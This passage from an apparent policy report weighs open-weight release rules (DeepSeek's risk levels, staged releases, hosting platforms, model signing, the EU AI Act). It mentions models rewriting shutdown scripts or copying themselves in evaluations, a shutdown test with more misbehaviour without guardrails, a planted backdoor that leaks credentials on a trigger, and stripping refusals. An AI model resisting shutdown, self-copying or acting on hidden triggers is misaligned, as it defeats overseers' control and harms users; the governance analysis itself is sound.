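In loss of control, the new model only equals the best open one, which is enough for L2. This area is also the hardest to score. Evaluators can compare models' ability to copy themselves to another machine, because that is a skill. But rewriting a shutdown script is partly a tendency, and it is not obvious what it would mean for a model to be "below the strongest" in it. Evaluators would have to decide whether a weak model that often resists shutdown is more or less worrying than a strong one that rarely does.

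The 54 for chemical and biological risk is the hardest score to classify, because it is one point short of L3 and few tests of this kind are accurate to one point. The 54 is also an average, which matters if, for example, the new model scored 46 in chemistry and 62 in biology while the leading closed model scored 58 and 52. On biology alone, the new model would then be ahead of every closed model and clearly L3. DeepSeek treats chemistry and biology as a single area, so someone has to choose between averaging the two scores and using the higher one. The higher score is the better guide because an attacker needs only one weapon.

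Suppose the committee agrees and classifies the model as L3. The committee now needs a safety margin below its red line for biology, which it has set at 75. The model scores 30 with the server filters on, 62 with them off, and 69 after evaluators fine-tune it as an attacker would, which gives margins of 45, 13 and 6 points. The 45-point margin is irrelevant to a decision about weights because the filters aren't released with them. The committee should use the 6-point margin, and if the evaluators could be wrong by 5 points, the true margin might be only 1 point.

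DeepSeek's policy relies on expert judgement, not a fixed number, to decide whether a margin is sufficient. According to Actualno's *И в Китай се разтревожиха за безопасността*, the company says its red lines rest mainly on such judgement and on an emerging international discussion. Two honest committees could therefore reach opposite decisions about the 6 points.

Errors in testing rival models matter less than errors in testing DeepSeek's own model. DeepSeek can reach a closed rival only through its API, where refusals will lower the rival's biology score. That makes DeepSeek's new model look closer to the frontier and pushes it into a stricter level. Weak testing of the new model makes it look further from the frontier and pushes it into a more lenient level, so DeepSeek should spend most of its effort on testing its own model.

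The classification can also change while the model stays the same. Suppose DeepSeek delays the release, and two months later a competitor releases a closed model scoring 70 in biology. DeepSeek's model, at 62, drops to L2. If another company then releases an open-weight model scoring 65, DeepSeek's model drops to L1 and needs only the standard assessment, although an attacker could still bring it within 6 points of the red line. Özcan and colleagues criticised this moving baseline in OpenAI's reasoning about gpt-oss.

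Withholding a model usually achieves little once people can download a stronger one, unless the withheld model is much easier to use, for instance because it runs on a laptop while the stronger one needs a cluster. Comparing only the models' abilities won't reveal this difference.

### Green, yellow and red zones

Tse and colleagues sort models by how much risk remains after safeguards, and they give each of three zones its own response:

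- **Green:** the remaining risk is broadly acceptable, both for the model itself and for the versions people are likely to make of it, such as uncensored ones. The developer publishes the weights with documentation and collects feedback afterwards.
- **Yellow:** the risk is tolerable only with further measures by the developer and by hosting platforms. The developer restricts access or widens it in stages, for example by offering an API while it evaluates the weights.
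- **Red:** the model crosses a red line. The developer suspends or postpones the release and evaluates the model again.

The zones and DeepSeek's levels can classify the same model differently. For example, a model could lead the world in manipulation and still be far from the red line. DeepSeek would classify it as L3, while it would be green under the zones. This difference would cause few problems, because DeepSeek's analysis would find a wide margin and the committee could approve the release after some extra work.

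The reverse case is worse. If a company has already published a model that crosses a red line, a slightly weaker model that also crosses it is red under the zones but only L1 under DeepSeek's policy. The policy requires a red-line analysis only from L2 upwards, so the standard assessment would have to detect the problem. DeepSeek could fix this by adding a short red-line check at L1.

The yellow zone's restrictions work only while the developer controls access. Tse and colleagues mention controlled downloads for approved users as one option, but these can easily fail. Meta tried this with LLaMA, and the weights leaked in about a week. A cautious developer should treat yellow as permission to host the model, and wait until the evidence moves it to green before publishing the weights. That evidence will rarely be precise, because the remaining risk depends on whether safety training survives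 further training by strangers. Tse and colleagues want developers to report the wider uncertainty that results.

They also disagree with DeepSeek about loss of control. Their framework has red lines for it, but they leave it out of the risks that open release makes worse because they see no substantial evidence that it does. DeepSeek counts it as one of the four areas that can block release of the weights. Concordia AI's own shutdown test gives DeepSeek some support. The model misbehaved more than three times as often without the provider's guardrails, and every downloaded copy runs without them. One test of one model is weak evidence, but it is a reason to keep loss of control among the areas that can block release.

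### Fixed levels at OpenAI and Meta

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* has risk tiers for the same four areas as DeepSeek's policy, but adds radiological and nuclear weapons to the chemical and biological ones. For open weights, the best guide to OpenAI's practice is still gpt-oss, which the company judged against the High level in its Preparedness Framework. In biology, that level depends on what a model would let a novice do, so a rival's release can't change it.

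Meta took a similar approach in its February 2025 Frontier AI Framework. It classified a model as high risk if the model would significantly help someone carry out one of the framework's catastrophic scenarios, and said it would keep such a model inside the company until safeguards had reduced the risk.

A level defined by its outcome is the better basis for a release decision, because the outcome is what people want to prevent, but it is much harder to measure. Finding out whether a novice could make a known pathogen takes expensive trials, while almost anyone can run the same test on two models and see which scores higher. The relative comparison is most useful for deciding which models to examine most closely. DeepSeek uses it this way for L2 and L3, where the final decision depends on the red line.

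### Opening a model in stages

Thinking Machines, an American developer, starts from the access that each group of outsiders needs. It had just published the weights of two models, Inkling and Inkling-Small, after concluding that they were unlikely to add material risk to what existing open-weight models already posed. Thinking Machines' *A Safe Path to Open Weights* looks ahead to models for which that conclusion may not hold. At each step, the company wants to choose the most open option that the evidence supports. It gives four kinds of access before open weights, each with its own purpose:

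- **Early use by defenders**, who can look for weaknesses and repair their systems before others have the model. Anthropic did this with Claude Mythos Preview, a closed model that it first gave to a small group of trusted organisations.
- **Fine-tuning by vetted defenders**, who can build tools that detect or block attacks.
- **Direct access to the weights for vetted safety researchers**, who can study how the safeguards fail and how much a determined user could extract.
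- **Monitored access for the public**, which shows how people try to misuse the model while the provider can still stop them.

The steps don't have to come in this order or end with open weights. A model that stays closed this year may be safe to open later if defences have improved.

In the second step, customers fine-tune the model through an API, so the weights remain on the provider's servers. Thinking Machines argues that this captures most of the benefits of openness. It admits that customers could misuse such a service more seriously than an ordinary API, but the provider can still monitor them and revoke their access. The company runs its own fine-tuning service, Tinker, so it has a commercial interest in this step. Its argument is still sound for a business that wants a customised model, but weaker for a hospital that can't send its data to someone else's servers.

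Choosing how fast to widen access is difficult at every stage. Defenders have to work with a capable model to prepare for it, but each new group of users includes more people who might misuse it. If the developer moves too slowly, stronger models will appear before anyone can apply what the defenders learned.

Thinking Machines rightly calls its proposal "a high-level framework, not a complete release standard". The company has not yet said what evidence would justify moving to the next stage, how to treat uncertainty, what would make it pause, or how to measure whether defences are ready. It plans to publish these details, but until then it could describe almost any schedule as a staged release, even one chosen for marketing reasons.

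It does add one test that DeepSeek's levels lack. When it assessed Inkling, it first asked whether the model's dangerous abilities went beyond those of existing models. It then asked whether features such as image and audio input, or the ease of customising and running the model, would make existing abilities easier to use, which covers the laptop case.

### How Z.AI released GLM-5.3

Z.AI released GLM-5.3, a powerful open-weight model, in stages, citing the risk that people could use it for harm as well as good. It first gave the model to vetted security partners, who evaluated it in controlled settings, and then broadened access and offered an API. It published the full weights only after completing its safety evaluations and release preparations. This account comes from Tse and colleagues, three of whom work at Z.AI, and it includes no dates, partners' names, tests or results.

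In October 2026, the research institute Epoch AI published independent evidence about GLM-5.3's hacking ability. Its *Open-weight models* reports that GLM-5.3 was the best open-weight model on the institute's index of cyber capabilities, level with the best closed models of six to seven months earlier. On 29 October, the institute added that the model could turn published security fixes into working exploits before users had received the update.

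Under DeepSeek's policy, a model with this profile, ahead of every other open model and behind the leading closed models, would probably have been rated L2 for cyberattacks. DeepSeek would have had to analyse it against the red lines, reduce the risk and obtain the committee's approval. Z.AI's first step, the review by security partners, is close to what such a process should produce.

Outsiders cannot tell whether the review worked. The partners may have found the same ability, in which case Z.AI considered it acceptable and published the weights. Or they may have missed it, in which case a process that looked careful failed to detect one of the model's most important skills. A short public summary of what the partners tested would have shown which happened.

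Z.AI was arguably right to publish. Closed models had reached a comparable level half a year earlier, so defenders had that long to adapt. Software makers can also reduce this danger by shortening the time between publishing a fix and delivering it. But the better closed models came with monitoring and account bans, which the GLM-5.3 weights lack. The finding would have been most useful during the partner stage, when Z.AI could have warned software makers and held the weights until they had changed their schedules. A few weeks may not be enough for that, which is a reason to tie the next stage to a particular repair rather than a date.

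### Delays for safety and delays for sales

Many developers launch an API before publishing the weights, and the delay alone is not evidence of their motives. Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and uploaded the full weights on 27 July, a day ahead of schedule, according to the Jamestown Foundation's *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open Weight Models*. Eleven days is long enough to spot an obvious problem in the first users' conversations, but too short for defenders to build much protection.

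The schedule of a delay is better evidence of its purpose than the length. A developer that is waiting for evidence can't be sure of the release date in advance, because the evidence might be bad. Moonshot set a date and released the weights before it. It may have finished its safety tests before the launch and used the interval for something else, such as preparing the files. Without a stated reason, the delay should not count as evidence of caution.

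Developers have strong commercial reasons to delay releasing a model's weights. Once the weights are public under a permissive licence, cloud companies can sell access to the model without involving its developer, as Inc. Russia notes about DeepSeek R1. Until then the developer is the only seller, so it earns more the longer it waits, and the most if it never releases the weights.

Alibaba has divided its range along these lines. Qwen4-Max, launched in November with less attack-related training data, is closed. In December TechNode reported that Alibaba had released the weights of Qwen4-35B-A3B, a smaller model from the same family. This may reflect caution, since the smaller model is presumably less dangerous, but it also benefits Alibaba commercially, because customers who want the larger model have to pay Alibaba for it.

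DeepSeek's policy creates the same ambiguity. If the company withholds an L3 model, businesses that want it will depend more on DeepSeek's own cloud service. But DeepSeek also owes much of its popularity to open weights, which gives it a reason to publish a model it ought to withhold. It could therefore make either decision for commercial reasons and justify it on safety grounds.

A staged release served safety if the developer can name something that would have made it stop the release. OpenAI's nine-month release of GPT-2 comes closer to meeting this standard than most, because the company used the time between stages to look for misuse and published what its partners found. Z.AI has described the order of the steps in its release of GLM-5.3, but not what would have made it stop.

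### What outsiders can check

DeepSeek chooses the tests for its own models, runs them, picks the rival models for comparison, sets the red lines and decides how much margin is enough. The other developers discussed here also make their own release decisions, though OpenAI and Thinking Machines invited outside testers to look at particular models.

Chinese companies have so far disclosed especially little about their safety testing. An October 2026 analysis by the research firm SemiAnalysis, cited by Actualno, counted 857 models from nine leading Chinese AI companies and found published safety test results for only 3.6% of them, or about 31. This doesn't show that the companies were reckless, since many of the models may have been too weak to need such tests, but it does mean that outsiders have had little practice in checking the companies' judgement.

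The policy will improve this somewhat. DeepSeek has promised to confirm in the model card (the short document that accompanies a release) which risks it evaluated, and to explain why it published the model. A false statement would embarrass the company if an outside team later found a serious danger. However, the requirement applies to models that DeepSeek releases, and there will be less public evidence of how it made the hardest decisions. The company has not committed to publishing its full analysis of the safety margin for L3 models, and the written record it must keep is internal.

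Some of this secrecy is defensible. An attacker might learn from a full biological risk analysis which steps the model handles best. Fixed numerical limits also go out of date quickly, because models can become too capable for a test within months, while a committee that relies on judgement can respond to a danger that no test covers. Neither reason applies to the most useful facts. DeepSeek could name the models it used for comparison and the date on which it chose them, give its level in each of the four areas, say whether it fine-tuned the model before testing it, and report whether any committee member objected. This information would fit on one page of a model card without describing any dangerous tasks.

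## What hosting platforms and cloud services can control

DeepSeek's ethics committee can decide whether to publish a model's weights, but it has no control over them afterwards. Users usually rely on other companies to store the files and to provide the program or cloud service that runs them. Tse and colleagues expect identity checks and usage monitoring to shift to these intermediaries, and in their yellow zone, keeping risks tolerable depends partly on hosting platforms. How much an intermediary can do depends on whether it only distributes the files or also runs the model.

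### Who handles a model after release

Developers usually publish weights on a repository, a site that stores files for others to download. When Nvidia agreed to buy Hugging Face in September 2026, the repository had more than 18 million users and at least 3 million shared models, according to Nvidia figures in UA.News' *US Justice Department reviews Nvidia’s $12.9 billion deal with Hugging Face*. Alibaba's ModelScope plays a similar role in China, GitHub hosts models alongside ordinary code, and Civitai specialises in image generators. Users can run a model on their own computer, on a rented server, or through a company that runs it for them.

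| Intermediary | What it can see | What it can do | How a user gets around it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repository (Hugging Face, ModelScope, GitHub) | Accounts and downloads | Demand agreement to terms, ask for documentation, scan files, remove a model | Get the file from another site or person |
| Program for running models locally (Ollama, LM Studio) | Little or nothing once the model is running | Leave a model out of its built-in list | Load the file from a disk |
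| Cloud catalogue (Azure AI Foundry) | Who is paying and, for some services, the requests | Choose which models to list, scan them, add filters, close accounts | Rent a bare server and upload the weights |
| Company selling access through an API | Requests and answers | Check identities, filter, limit and monitor use, close accounts | Buy the same model from a competitor |

Programs that run models on a user's own computer offer the least control. Their developers could report what users type, but privacy is one of the main reasons people run models at home.

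A company that sells access to an open-weight model has almost the same powers as the provider of a closed one. It can filter requests, close accounts and limit how often a customer uses the model. That limit would slow an attacker who needs hundreds of attempts at one problem. OpenAI estimated that gpt-oss would need that many on the hardest hacking exercises. If the developer publishes a corrected version, the company can move all its customers to it at once.

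Competition weakens these controls. A customer who loses access to a closed model has to use a different one, but a customer turned away by one provider of an open-weight model can buy access to the same model elsewhere. Refusing a customer therefore loses the provider business but delays an attacker only briefly. Providers could share the names of customers they have removed for serious misuse, but they would first have to agree on what counts as serious and give people a way to challenge a listing.

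Someone who rents a bare server gets even less supervision. The cloud company knows who is paying and how much computing power they use, but it doesn't normally read the model's output.

Cloud companies still have considerable influence over the largest models, because most users don't own a cluster and have to go through a company that does. They have almost no influence over a small model that runs on a laptop, or over a government with its own cluster.

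### What a gated download achieves

Hugging Face lets developers gate a model, so that users must accept its licence and share their contact details before downloading it. *Moderating model marketplaces* (Gorwa and Veale, 2023) gives the coding model StarCoder as an example. Courts are generally more willing to enforce terms that users clicked to accept than terms they never had to open. Gating also gives the developer a list of accounts, though an account name and an email address do little to prove a user's identity. In 2018, GitHub tried an even weaker gate by letting only logged-in users download a popular face-swapping tool. It apparently dropped the restriction the following year.

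The licence on a gated model may not be enforceable either. *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models* (2024) notes that most such licences are copyright licences, that it is unclear whether copyright covers a model's weights, and that some lawyers argue a developer cannot sue a person who got the model from another user. By December 2024 no developer seemed to have tried to enforce responsible-use terms in court, even after clear misuse, according to *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* (2024).

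Licences still influence companies that have lawyers and something to lose, and *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models* predicts that most of them will comply. Developers adopted licences with use restrictions quickly for a time. OpenRAIL, a family of licences that forbids a list of harmful uses, rose from 0.54% of Hugging Face's model repositories in late September 2022 to 9.81% four months later, according to figures cited by Gorwa and Veale. But Tse and colleagues warn that restrictions often disappear when people upload derivatives. Gates have the same problem, because anyone who passes one can publish an ungated modified copy.

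Platforms could require more information in model cards. For a derivative, the most useful facts are which model it came from, what its maker changed, and whether the change weakened its refusals. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) argues that today's cards don't give downstream users what they need. A platform that required these facts could remove a model for a false or missing card without testing the model itself.

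### What the written rules cover

Hugging Face had no content policy for models when it faced its first hard case. In 2022 Yannic Kilcher, a machine learning researcher and YouTuber, created GPT-4chan by fine-tuning the open model GPT-J on more than 130 million posts from 4chan's "politically incorrect" board, a centre of far-right hate. He let a chatbot built on GPT-4chan post there more than 30,000 times. He also uploaded the model to Hugging Face, where visitors could download it or try it in their browser. A graduate student who fed it harmless tweets got a racial slur in reply to one and an antisemitic conspiracy theory in reply to another.

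Three days after the upload, Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, offered to keep the model up if Kilcher added warnings and switched off the browser version and one-click deployment. The company later blocked access altogether, as Gorwa and Veale recount. The compromise had some merit because it would have kept the model available to people who study toxic speech while making it less convenient for everyone else. The same restrictions would do much less to prevent misuse of a model with dangerous knowledge of biology, because the people of most concern would be willing to spend an evening setting it up.

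Hugging Face then wrote fuller rules. By August 2023 its list of restricted content included several entries relevant to dangerous capabilities:

- content that promotes high-risk activities, including weapons development;
- content that attempts to transmit or generate code designed to damage computers or break into them;
- malware and other malicious code;
- content that breaks an applicable licence.

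Staff would also consider a model's origin, how its developers handled it and how people had used it.

These rules work best against models made for a harmful purpose, as GPT-4chan nearly was. They fit general-purpose models poorly. A model that can troubleshoot a virology experiment neither promotes weapons nor was designed to, yet it could do far more damage than a chatbot that produces slurs. The list set no capability threshold above which a model needed safeguards, and it had no entry for derivatives whose makers had removed the refusals. Read literally, the entry on generating attack code might cover most good coding models, though the staff presumably did not apply it that way.

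GitHub chose a narrower rule after a dispute in 2021, when it removed code demonstrating four flaws in Microsoft Exchange, an email system. Hacking groups were already exploiting the flaws. Security researchers routinely publish such code once a repair is available, and many objected to the removal, partly because Microsoft owned both GitHub and Exchange. GitHub's final policy focused on cases where attackers use its servers to deliver malware during an active attack. Staff can apply this rule without guessing how someone might later use a file. However, it offers almost no protection against a dangerous model, because someone can download the weights and then plan and carry out an attack without using GitHub's servers.

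### Removals and the copies that survived

DeepNude shows how hard it is to enforce even a clear rule. The app, released in 2019, turned photographs of clothed women into fake nude images. Its creator withdrew it after an outcry, but others reverse-engineered the model and put it on GitHub. GitHub quickly removed those copies for breaking its rules, yet Gorwa and Veale found several copycat versions on the site in autumn 2023.

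The image generator Stable Diffusion 1.5 is a more serious case. After its release, it emerged that the model could produce child sexual abuse material. It was eventually withdrawn but is still widely available, according to Transformer's *The problem with DeepSeek*. Casper and colleagues report that modified open-weight image models have become the most common tools for making synthetic material of this kind. The removal was easy to justify, but by then there were too many copies for it to stop the abuse.

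Many image models were also available from more than one site to begin with. Civitai offered many of the same base models as Hugging Face, with sample pictures and simpler controls. By August 2023 it had tens of thousands of customised versions and an estimated 25 to 30 million visits a month. If one site had removed a model, many users would have gone to the other.

Removing a model can still make it harder to obtain. Removal breaks links in tutorials and in software that downloads the model automatically, and new users have to find another copy and trust whoever uploaded it. Casper and colleagues accept that withdrawing a model from service can make it much less accessible. It is hard to estimate how many people this stops, because download counts do not include people who look for a model and give up.

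### Counting models without safeguards

Casper and colleagues report thousands of open-weight text models that people have fine-tuned specifically to disable safeguards. Like CBS News' count of "abliterated" models, this figure covers files, so it reflects interest in making such models but doesn't measure how many people use them.

Download totals would be more informative, but they don't measure how many people use a model. One enthusiast may download it onto five machines, while a company may download it once and serve thousands of customers. The same stripped model may also appear in a dozen compressed sizes, each with its own download count. Searching by name also misses any derivative whose name doesn't indicate that it was stripped.

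A better count would group models by descent. Tse and colleagues describe methods for identifying which base model a variant came from, and a project that maps public repositories into a searchable atlas. A determined person can defeat these identification methods, but most hobbyists have no reason to try. Cisco has studied whether a model's descent can still be detected after further training and release by a different publisher. It tested two methods, one comparing weights and the other comparing behaviour, on Nvidia's Nemotron models, some of which are derived from Alibaba's Qwen.

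With a family tree of this kind, Hugging Face could add up the downloads of a model's known descendants that no longer refuse harmful requests, and report how soon after the model's release the first such descendant appeared. Both numbers would help developers decide whether to publish a successor, and Hugging Face already has the download records.

### Signatures and scans

Removing a model's refusals endangers other people, but a tampered model can also harm the person who downloads it. Microsoft and Nvidia published joint guidance on this and other risks in October 2026. Help Net Security's *With open-weight AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises* summarises its main advice as "establish provenance before behavior", meaning that an organisation should confirm where a file came from before testing how the model acts.

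Cryptographic signing makes this possible in three steps:

1. The developer runs the model's files through a formula that produces a short code, called a digest. Changing even one number in the weights changes the digest.
2. The developer signs the digest with a private key that nobody else holds, and publishes the signature with the model.
3. The user computes the digest again from the downloaded files and checks it against the signature, using the developer's public certificate.

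A valid signature shows that a model's files are the ones the developer signed. Nvidia signs all the models it hosts in its NGC catalogue, and the Coalition for Secure AI (2025), an industry group, recommends signing as a basis for trust between model developers and users. If a model has no signature, Microsoft and Nvidia advise organisations to record its integrity as an open risk.

Testing alone can't rule out a backdoor, because a well-made one stays hidden until something triggers it. The security company ProjectDiscovery put one into Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with a public dataset and a rented processor. When the researchers ran the model as a coding assistant, it disclosed a project's credentials after the trigger appeared. In another experiment, Pillar Security and Fujitsu Research of Europe planted a backdoor by changing about 0.02% of a model's parameters. An evaluator who didn't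 know the trigger could run thousands of ordinary tests on either model and find nothing wrong.

A signature proves who published a file, but not that the publisher is honest or the model is safe. If a developer trains a backdoor into its own model, the signature will still be valid. Fine-tuning changes the weights, so the original signature does not match any derivative. Whoever makes the derivative has to sign it again, ideally with a record of the signed model it came from, and users then have to decide whether they trust that signer too. Signing does nothing to stop misuse, because someone who wants a model without refusals will not care that the original developer's signature no longer matches.

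Repositories and cloud catalogues also scan files for malicious code. Developers have often distributed models in a format called Pickle, which can run arbitrary programs when someone opens the file, and attackers have used it to hide malware. According to VPN Central's *Microsoft says Azure AI Foundry scans high-visibility AI models for malware*, Microsoft also checks the best-known models in its catalogue for backdoors and tampering, but concedes that scans can't catch everything. Researchers at F5 Labs warn against treating a repository's scan as a guarantee.

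A clean malware scan suggests that a model file will not harm the computer that opens it, but a model that gives effective instructions for making a pathogen could still pass. A platform that labels a model "safe" after such a scan should say what it scanned for, because users could easily misunderstand the label.

### Should platforms act as gatekeepers?

Hosting platforms are an attractive place to enforce release standards because there are few of them. If Hugging Face required a summary of worst-case tests for every model near the frontier, the rule would apply to Chinese and American developers alike, and no company could gain an advantage by skipping the tests. A platform can also change its rules in weeks, while passing a law may take years.

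The most practical objection to platform controls is that platforms host too many models to evaluate each one. If Hugging Face's staff spent one hour on each of its 3 million models, the review would take about 1,700 people a full year, and an hour is far too short to find out what a fine-tuned model can do. But only a small fraction of these models are near the frontier. The platform could ask the developers of those models for evidence and give derivatives the same classification as their base model, unless someone shows that a change made them more dangerous. This would take far less work, though it depends on tracing derivatives reliably.

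Strict rules may also drive developers away. They can publish weights on their own websites or on ModelScope, which may not follow an American competitor's policy. A platform's main leverage is its convenience, which is probably enough for it to require a page of documentation without losing many developers. Requiring an expensive outside evaluation would risk losing more of them, unless the other large repositories did the same.

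Relying on hosting platforms to control models also risks giving a private company power over research and speech. In 2023 Hugging Face removed a model that appeared to let users make recordings of Xi Jinping singing. Staff cited the licence of the underlying software, which prohibited political and religious uses. A related repository named after Winnie-the-Pooh, a character often used to mock Xi, disappeared without any published request. Hugging Face at first redacted the record of the request to remove the Xi model. After journalists reported on Gorwa and Veale's research, the company attributed the request to the rightsholder, but whether officials had applied pressure remains unclear. GitHub received a similar demand from China in 2021 but apparently left many of the listed projects available to users in Europe.

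Enforcing every licence leads to strange results. The licence of Baichuan 2, a Chinese language model, forbids users to break Chinese law, so a platform that enforced it consistently would apply Chinese law to researchers in Berlin or Chicago. Meta's Llama 2 licence barred people from using the model to improve other models, and a platform that enforced this term would mainly protect Meta from competition.

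GitHub handled youtube-dl, a program for downloading online videos, better. It removed the program in 2020 after a complaint from the American recording industry, then restored it after a public outcry and legal advice. It also set up a $1 million fund to help developers contest similar complaints. Hugging Face would need comparable support for developers before it took more power to remove models, because a student whose research model is removed is unlikely to hire a lawyer.

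Platforms are better suited to enforcing narrow, public rules than to judging how dangerous a model is. They can require developers of derivative models to name the base model, respond quickly when an outside evaluator documents a serious problem, and publish their reasons for each removal. The people who decide which capabilities are too dangerous to publish should be able to test for them and have no financial interest in the decision.

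### Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face

That last condition will be harder to meet if a chipmaker owns the largest repository. Nvidia agreed in September 2026 to buy Hugging Face for about $12.93 billion. The price includes roughly $11.9 billion for Hugging Face's investors and up to about $1 billion in equity to retain employees, according to Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Edges Down On DOJ Interest In $12.9 Billion Hugging Face*.

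The US Justice Department has asked whether buying Hugging Face would let Nvidia capture a fundamental distribution point for AI, according to NDTV's *Exclusive-US DOJ is inquiring about Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face, sources say*. Officials are also looking at how Nvidia could use the platform to harm its rivals, according to Mint's *Could Nvidia control how AI models reach developers?*. These questions are not evidence of wrongdoing and may not lead to a lawsuit. On 4 December, Nvidia still expected to complete the purchase in the first half of 2027 if regulators approved it, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Still Targets First-Half 2027 Close for Hugging Face Deal* (2026).

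Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has made four promises, which Inside the Suits' *NVIDIA buys Hugging Face* (2026) tracks:

- Hugging Face will stay open to the whole AI industry.
- Anyone can go on uploading and downloading the models and datasets they choose.
- The platform will continue to support other companies' chips.
- Nobody will need Nvidia's hardware to build on the platform or deploy models through it.

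Three of the promises appear in a filing with the US securities regulator, but the one about not needing Nvidia's hardware depends on Huang's word. His word looked unreliable in November, when he resigned. The board reinstated him, and he returned on 1 December.

The Justice Department is asking about competition, but the promise about uploads matters more for safety. Taken literally, it would prevent Hugging Face from removing anything, including a model like GPT-4chan. Huang probably meant that the present rules would continue. Even so, a company that has promised regulators and customers an open platform will find it awkward to add stricter conditions for dangerous models.

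Nvidia would also have a commercial interest in many of Hugging Face's decisions. It sells the chips on which people run open-weight models, so wider distribution helps its main business, and it signed the July letter against premature restrictions. It also publishes Nemotron, which competes with other models on Hugging Face. If the US government restricted Chinese models, as parts of the Trump administration considered in July, Hugging Face would have to decide whether the restriction covered derivatives, including the Nemotron releases that its new owner built on Qwen.

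## What the law requires of an open-weight release

No major government now has a general ban on publishing the weights of a powerful model. The European Union requires the most of developers before they publish. California and New York require the largest companies to disclose how they manage catastrophic risks. China regulates AI services offered to its own public and has proposed export controls that would cover weights. Most of these duties fall on developers, and few on the platforms that store the files.

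| | European Union | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different treatment of open weights | Less paperwork, but not for the most powerful models | None in California's law; the voluntary federal review leaves open weights out | Easier export procedure, still in draft |
| Before release | Copyright policy and data summary; for the most powerful models, also notification, testing and risk reduction | Public report on the model and, for large companies, a risk framework | Export registration for listed technologies; security assessment for many public services |
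| After release | Incident reports and updated documents for the most powerful models | Incident reports | Content and user-protection duties for whoever runs a public service |
| Enforcer | European Commission, through its AI Office | State attorneys general | Cyberspace Administration for services, Commerce Ministry for exports |
| Enforcement so far | Formal information requests in August 2026 | No known case about published weights | Companies have registered releases since October 2026 |

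### The EU's open-source exemption

The EU AI Act's separate rules for general-purpose models have applied to new models since August 2025. The European Commission's *General FAQ* usually counts a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic) and it can generate language, or turn text into images or video. The company that puts the model on the European market is its provider, even if the model is free.

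Every provider must adopt a policy for respecting EU copyright law and publish a summary of its training data. Providers of closed models must also write technical documentation for the authorities, give information to companies that build on the model and, if they are based outside the EU, appoint a representative there. Providers that release a model under a free and open-source licence are exempt from these further duties, because anyone can already inspect much of what the documents would describe.

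Many downloadable models don't qualify for the EU AI Act's open-source exemptions. The licence has to let anyone use, change and redistribute the model, and the provider has to publish the weights with information on the model's architecture and use. A licence that bans commercial use or requires very large companies to ask permission disqualifies the release. These details come from the Commission's guidelines, which are not binding, but Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked 27* notes that the Commission will base its enforcement on them.

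The exemption ends when a model poses systemic risk, meaning that it is capable enough to cause serious harm across the EU. The Act presumes this once training has used more than 10²⁵ operations. A developer can estimate the figure as six times the number of parameters active for each token times the number of training tokens. For example, 100 billion active parameters and 20 trillion tokens give about 1.2 × 10²⁵, which is slightly over the threshold. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk.

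Releasing a model openly can replace a document that describes it, but doesn't make the model less dangerous. Recital 112 of the Act also gives a practical reason to involve the authorities early, since a provider may find it harder to comply after releasing an open-source model.

A provider has to notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching 10²⁵ training operations or learning that it will. It can argue that its model is an exception, for instance because the model lacks the dangerous capabilities listed in the Code of Practice, according to *What Open-Source Developers Need to Know about the EU AI Act's Rules*. Otherwise it has to test the model, including by attacking it, reduce the systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. A provider that has met these duties can publish the model without waiting for approval.

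### The Code of Practice and the Commission's powers

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts finished in July 2025, turns these broad duties into specific steps. Signing it is voluntary, and providers can show that they comply in other ways. Signatories whose models pose systemic risk write a safety framework and give the AI Office a report on each model around the time of release. They report serious incidents within 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm.

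The Code requires signatories to protect a model's weights only until they publish them, and not at all if the model is less capable than one that people can already download. The exemption for weaker models is reasonable for theft, since a thief gains little from a model weaker than a free one. Özcan and colleagues note that the Code emphasises safeguards and documentation before release because misuse of a published model is hard to monitor.

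The Commission has been able to enforce the model rules since 2 August 2026. It can demand information, evaluate a model itself, and fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. On 24 August the AI Office sent formal requests to leading laboratories about their security practices, according to Wright (2026), in *AI Round-Up*. Such requests are the mildest of the Commission's powers, and the strongest is an order to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. That order would work well for a model offered through an API but could not remove weights from private machines.

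Providers of models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply, according to the European Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*. The later deadline applies to DeepSeek R1 but not to gpt-oss, which OpenAI released on 5 August 2025. The Commission's proposal to postpone the rules for high-risk AI systems, which Mondaq's *Winter AI Wrap* describes, did not cover the duties of model providers.

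### When a modifier becomes a provider

Someone who changes a model becomes a provider only if the change significantly affects its generality, capabilities or systemic risk, as Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline* explains. The main sign of such a change is that it uses more than a third of the computing power that went into the original model. For a model trained with 2 × 10²⁵ operations, that threshold is about 6.7 × 10²⁴ operations. A modifier who can't find out the original figure instead uses a threshold of a third of 10²⁵ operations for a model with systemic risk and a third of 10²³ for any other, according to WilmerHale's *European Commission Issues Guidelines for Providers of General-Purpose AI Models* (2025).

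A modifier who crosses the one-third threshold usually has to document only the change and the data used for it. But if the original model posed systemic risk, the modifier takes on all the systemic-risk duties, including notification, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models*. According to Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), the one-third test doesn't apply to the original developer, whose later training counts as work on the same model. The developer therefore can't avoid its duties by calling a fine-tuned version a new product.

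The Commission expects few current modifications to reach the threshold, according to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025). That spares thousands of small businesses, but also nearly everyone who removes safeguards. The fine-tuning attack in *Deep Ignorance* used only about 1/1,800 as much text as the models' original training, and refusal ablation can take even less effort. Because the one-third test is only indicative, the Commission could still argue that removing a model's safeguards changes the systemic risk, but it would have to find whoever uploaded the modified model. In practice, the original provider's assessment before release is the best opportunity to deal with such changes.

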